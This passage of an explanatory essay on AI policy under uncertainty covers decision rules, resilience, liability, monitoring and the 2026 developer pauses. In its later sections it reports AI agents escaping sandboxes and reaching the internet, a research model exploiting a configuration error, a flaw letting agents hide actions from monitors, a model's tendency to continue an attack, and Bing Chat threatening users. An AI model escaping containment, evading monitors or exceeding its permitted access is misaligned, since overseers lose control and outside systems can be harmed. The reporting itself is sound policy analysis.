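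Nobody can yet guarantee how a trained model will behave in every case, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, deterministic rules can restrict what surrounds the model more reliably than the model itself.

The strength of the objection depends on what a framework claims. It is strong against a developer that reports a "moderate" risk, calls it acceptable and offers no way to check either judgement. It is much weaker against a duty to report a serious cyber breach within five days, because reporting is useful whether the yearly chance of a breach is 1% or 20%, and each report adds evidence for the next assessment.

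## How can decisions be made before the uncertainty is resolved?

Reporting duties are light enough that a government can adopt them without knowing how large a risk is. Deciding whether to ban a product or delay a new model is harder, because a mistake in either direction can have serious consequences. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Xavier explains that a government that acts early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

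David Collingridge described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Suppose a health ministry wants every hospital's AI agent to consult a pharmacist before it changes a prescription. If only three hospitals use such agents, the ministry can arrange this quickly, but it has little evidence that the check is necessary. Once 3,000 hospitals have reorganised their pharmacies around agents that work alone, the ministry may have plenty of evidence, but the hospitals would have to hire thousands of pharmacists to add the check.

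Deciding before the uncertainty is resolved matters because AI is spreading quickly. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD figures cited in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026).

But Collingridge's account doesn't fit AI perfectly. Waiting may bring less knowledge than he assumed, because developers replace models before anyone has finished studying them. Control can also last longer than he assumed. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update from hundreds of millions of users. The developer of an open-weight model loses the ability to withdraw it on the day of release, and so needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand than a developer that keeps its model on its own servers.

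### Does proof have to come first?

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should hold risks to "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting policies that commit them heavily. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get.

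One reason Casper and colleagues give is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Another is that a new danger leaves no record until it first causes harm. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded on the tenth. Nine safe flights are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28% per flight, so they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. It is therefore reasonable to ask who benefits from a delay, although a request for more evidence can also be sincere.

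Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 measures, such as registering advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and requiring independent risk assessments. One would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that companies could not treat the paperwork as a formality. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted this measure.

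In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 other scholars published a paper in *Science* on how policy can speed up the production of evidence. In an interview with Stanford HAI, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation. He wants companies to let outsiders test models before release and to publish how much time and access the testers had. He also wants legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends policies that generate evidence, because current evidence is so limited.

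There is still no agreement on how much proof a government needs before it adopts substantive regulation. Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of process regulation. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but reports take staff time to read, and the EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people.

### Four ways to decide

How much proof is enough depends on what the regulation costs. Suppose an AI system may cause harm that costs 100 if nobody prevents it, and regulation would cut the harm to 20. If the harm has a probability *p* and the regulation costs *c*, waiting costs 100*p* on average and regulating costs *c* + 20*p*. Regulating is therefore cheaper when

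p > c / 80

If the regulation costs 10, the government should adopt it once the probability exceeds 12.5%. If it costs 60, the probability has to exceed 75%.

A government that has no probability for the harm could try to minimise its worst regret, the difference between what it loses and what it would have lost by making the best decision in hindsight. Suppose regulation costs 10 and would reduce the harm from 100 to 20. If the government regulates and no harm was coming, its regret is 10. If it waits and the harm occurs, it loses 100 instead of 30, a regret of 70, so it should regulate. If regulation costs 60 instead, the regret is 60 for regulating unnecessarily but only 20 for waiting when the harm occurs, so the government should wait.

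The precautionary principle has many versions. A strict one is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 100 without regulation, 30 with the cheap regulation and 80 with the expensive one, so a government that follows this version would adopt either regulation rather than none.

| Method | Regulation costs 10 | Regulation costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | Regulate if *p* is above 12.5% | Regulate if *p* is above 75% |
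| Least worst regret | Regulate | Wait |
| Least bad worst outcome | Regulate | Regulate |

The government knows equally little about the harm in both columns. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to act and no reason to wait.

Minimising average cost requires a probability, which may be missing. The other two methods implicitly assume one. In this example, minimising the worst regret always leads to the same decision as assuming a probability of 50%, and strict precaution to the same decision as assuming 100%. A government that considers the harm very unlikely has good reason to reject both assumptions. Precaution can also be a reason to oppose regulation, because the worst outcome of regulating can be terrible too. For example, keeping a powerful model from the people who defend hospitals might allow an attack that they would otherwise have stopped.

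Irreversible harm changes the result because the loss continues. If the harm costs 100 a year for ten years, the regulation costing 60 reduces the total loss from 1,000 to 200. The probability of harm above which the regulation is worth its cost falls from 75% to 7.5%. This reasoning fails for human extinction, because people don't agree on how large that loss would be.

### Preparing to withstand harm

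A fourth approach is to reduce the damage from whatever happens. Régis and colleagues describe a guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. It recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt as knowledge improves. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping a copy of its patient records offline, separating its network from those of other hospitals, and practising how to work without its AI agent.

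RAND (2026) similarly argues that the central goal of AI policy should be resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. It considers the existing wait-and-see approach a failure.

Resilience is attractive under uncertainty because an offline copy is useful whether an AI agent, a criminal or a flood destroys the original. Suppose such measures cost 15, save 10 in ordinary breakdowns and halve the harm from AI to 50. The total cost is then 55 if the AI harm occurs and 5 if it doesn't. These measures are cheaper on average than waiting once the probability of harm exceeds 10%, and cheaper than the regulation costing 60 at any probability. The regulation costing 10 is better still if the probability is above about 17%. (The figures for resilience are as invented as the rest.)

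The calculation assumes that people can recover. Offline records will not help patients who have already died, and no society could rebuild after extinction. Resilience also moves work from the developer to everyone else, even though one developer might repair a dangerous model for less money than 3,000 hospitals would spend preparing for it. A British guide summarised in BlueDot Narrated's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* therefore ranks measures and favours those that act where a risk first arises.

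### Paying for harm afterwards

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, doubts that regulators can prevent harm that nobody can foresee. She thinks the EU and the United States have borrowed risk management from an older kind of software that engineers could specify precisely. Because some harm is inevitable while society learns about generative AI, she prefers rules for particular uses and compensation for the people it harms. Insurance would cover some unexpected losses without discouraging useful products.

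This could work well for the hospital agent that cancels the wrong appointment. The harm is small, the cause is easy to trace, and a rule for medical scheduling can specify who has to pay. Companies that make many such mistakes would face higher premiums, and insurers would gradually collect the data that assessors lack.

The company may be unable to pay for very large harm. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $100 billion disaster. The average harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its average loss is $50 million. Liability would therefore give it a financial reason to spend up to $50 million on prevention, when up to $1 billion would be justified. Insurance is unlikely to close this gap while insurers exclude losses that could reach them all at once. Liability also cannot compensate people who have died. Rules for particular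 uses don't cover harm that occurs before a product is put to any use, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### What is more information worth?

A government can also pay to learn more before it decides. Suppose the probability of harm is 10% and regulation costs 10. Waiting costs 10 on average, while regulating costs 12 once the harm it fails to prevent is included, so the government would wait. If a trial could show for certain whether the harm would occur, the government would regulate only when necessary, and the average cost would fall to 3. The trial is therefore worth up to 7. If there is a one-in-five chance that the harm arrives before the trial ends, the trial's value falls to 5.6.

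Real trials are less conclusive, and some are no use for this decision because no result would change it. For example, if the most alarming result would raise the probability from 2% to 6%, the government would still wait.

Trials with users are often slow, and developers may release better models before the results appear, as happened with the laboratory trial of novices. Researchers could save time by recruiting participants and preparing the tasks before the next model is released. A staged release is quicker than a trial and shows how ordinary people use a model, but a patient attacker can wait for the full release.

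Monitoring provides information continuously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This new procedure makes pausing the default. In June, before it was adopted, staff let a run continue after the alert.

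An hour is still a long time for fast agents. At their July rate, OpenAI's agents would have exchanged about 570 messages in an hour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company that spends $1 billion a year on this computing would pay about $200 million more. Monitoring would pay for itself, on average, if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 4% to 2%.

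Incident reports can help companies that were not involved. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic's earliest incident had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

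Xavier suggests deciding in advance which capabilities or incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls, an independent review or a suspension. A company may find it easier to accept such a condition before it knows which product the condition will delay.

### The pauses of 2026

A pause gives people time to investigate while the danger is smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after their agents acted outside their limits. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

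| Pause | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |

In addition to the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold over the summer, and on 7 August it paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It did not wait for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level.

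The September pause produced the clearest findings. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw, in a data compression tool called Brotli that much web software uses, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but no new version came out until OpenAI reported the problem. The pause therefore also benefited people who had never used OpenAI's products.

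In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, so the summer pause had evidently not removed every weakness. OpenAI says it contained that incident, though it had failed to contain the attack on Hugging Face. Its monitoring may have improved, but two such different incidents are weak evidence of that. METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the repairs.

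Anthropic learned that it had to control its outside testers as well as its models. It now requires the testers to use sandboxes without internet access, monitor tests continuously and check whether a task is impossible, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It restarted in stages and kept some higher-risk training environments closed until staff had reviewed them or improved the detector that blocks suspicious actions, the Russian site iXBT reported in *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

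It is harder to establish how much the companies gave up. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Anthropic temporarily moved 150 product engineers to security. METR's time horizon allows a rough estimate of the effect of a pause. If horizons double every four months and a two-week pause delays progress by exactly two weeks, the company's best model on any later date will have a horizon about 8% shorter than it would have had without the pause. Adding the 11-day pause increases the difference to about 13%. Customers would hardly notice, though it could matter to a company in a close race.

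It is also unclear how much of the benefit required a pause. OpenAI could have tested its sandboxes while training continued, but then more agents could have exploited the flaws before anybody repaired them. A company could make its next pause more informative by announcing beforehand which findings would extend it and letting outsiders check the repairs before work resumes.

### The debate about slowing down

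Short pauses barely change the overall pace of development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes his warning that commercial competition can worsen the risks of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and losing control of AI systems. He had come to believe that investing in risk prevention was not enough. Anthropic wants any slowdown to be coordinated and verifiable, and argues that alignment and security have to mature faster than capabilities.

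A slower pace would help risk assessors. If time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow 1.7-fold during a six-month assessment instead of 2.8-fold. Whether slowing down is worth the lost benefits depends on the size of the danger. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade, and says the field has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with him should accept a delay that sacrifices very large benefits if it would substantially reduce the danger. However, his figure is a personal judgement and has the weaknesses of such estimates.

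The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) takes the opposing view. It argues that experts have reached no consensus on extinction, and that the recent incidents resulted mainly from engineering and oversight flaws that known security practices can fix. It recommends that Congress require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and incidents, clarify who is liable for harm, and fund more safety research.

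The editorial's account of the incidents is incomplete, because Mythos 5's tendency to continue an attack contributed to them along with the faulty sandboxes. The lack of consensus on extinction also does not show that the risk is low. The editorial's case for preferring specific measures is stronger, since disclosure and better sandboxes would be useful even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high.

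A slowdown could also fail because competitors ignore it. Casper estimates that open-weight models are six months behind the leading ones. If that is right, and the leading companies halved their pace for a year while developers of open-weight models kept theirs, the gap would close. The most capable models would then include some that nobody can monitor or recall. The gap might close more slowly, because developers of open-weight models learn from the leading companies. This is still a serious objection to a slowdown by a few companies, and it is why Anthropic insists on coordination.

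Governments worry about rival countries in the same way. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson argues that the benefit a country gets from AI is what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country well prepared for repeated accidents could therefore end up ahead of one that developed the most advanced systems first. His argument supports investing in safety during a race, but it would not reassure a government that fears a rival could gain a decisive military advantage within a year.

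Governments can prepare for a slowdown before they settle this dispute. They could work out now how inspectors would verify one, which is difficult because developers can improve a model without a large new training run. This work would cost little compared with a slowdown, and without it governments might be unable to enforce an agreement when they want one.
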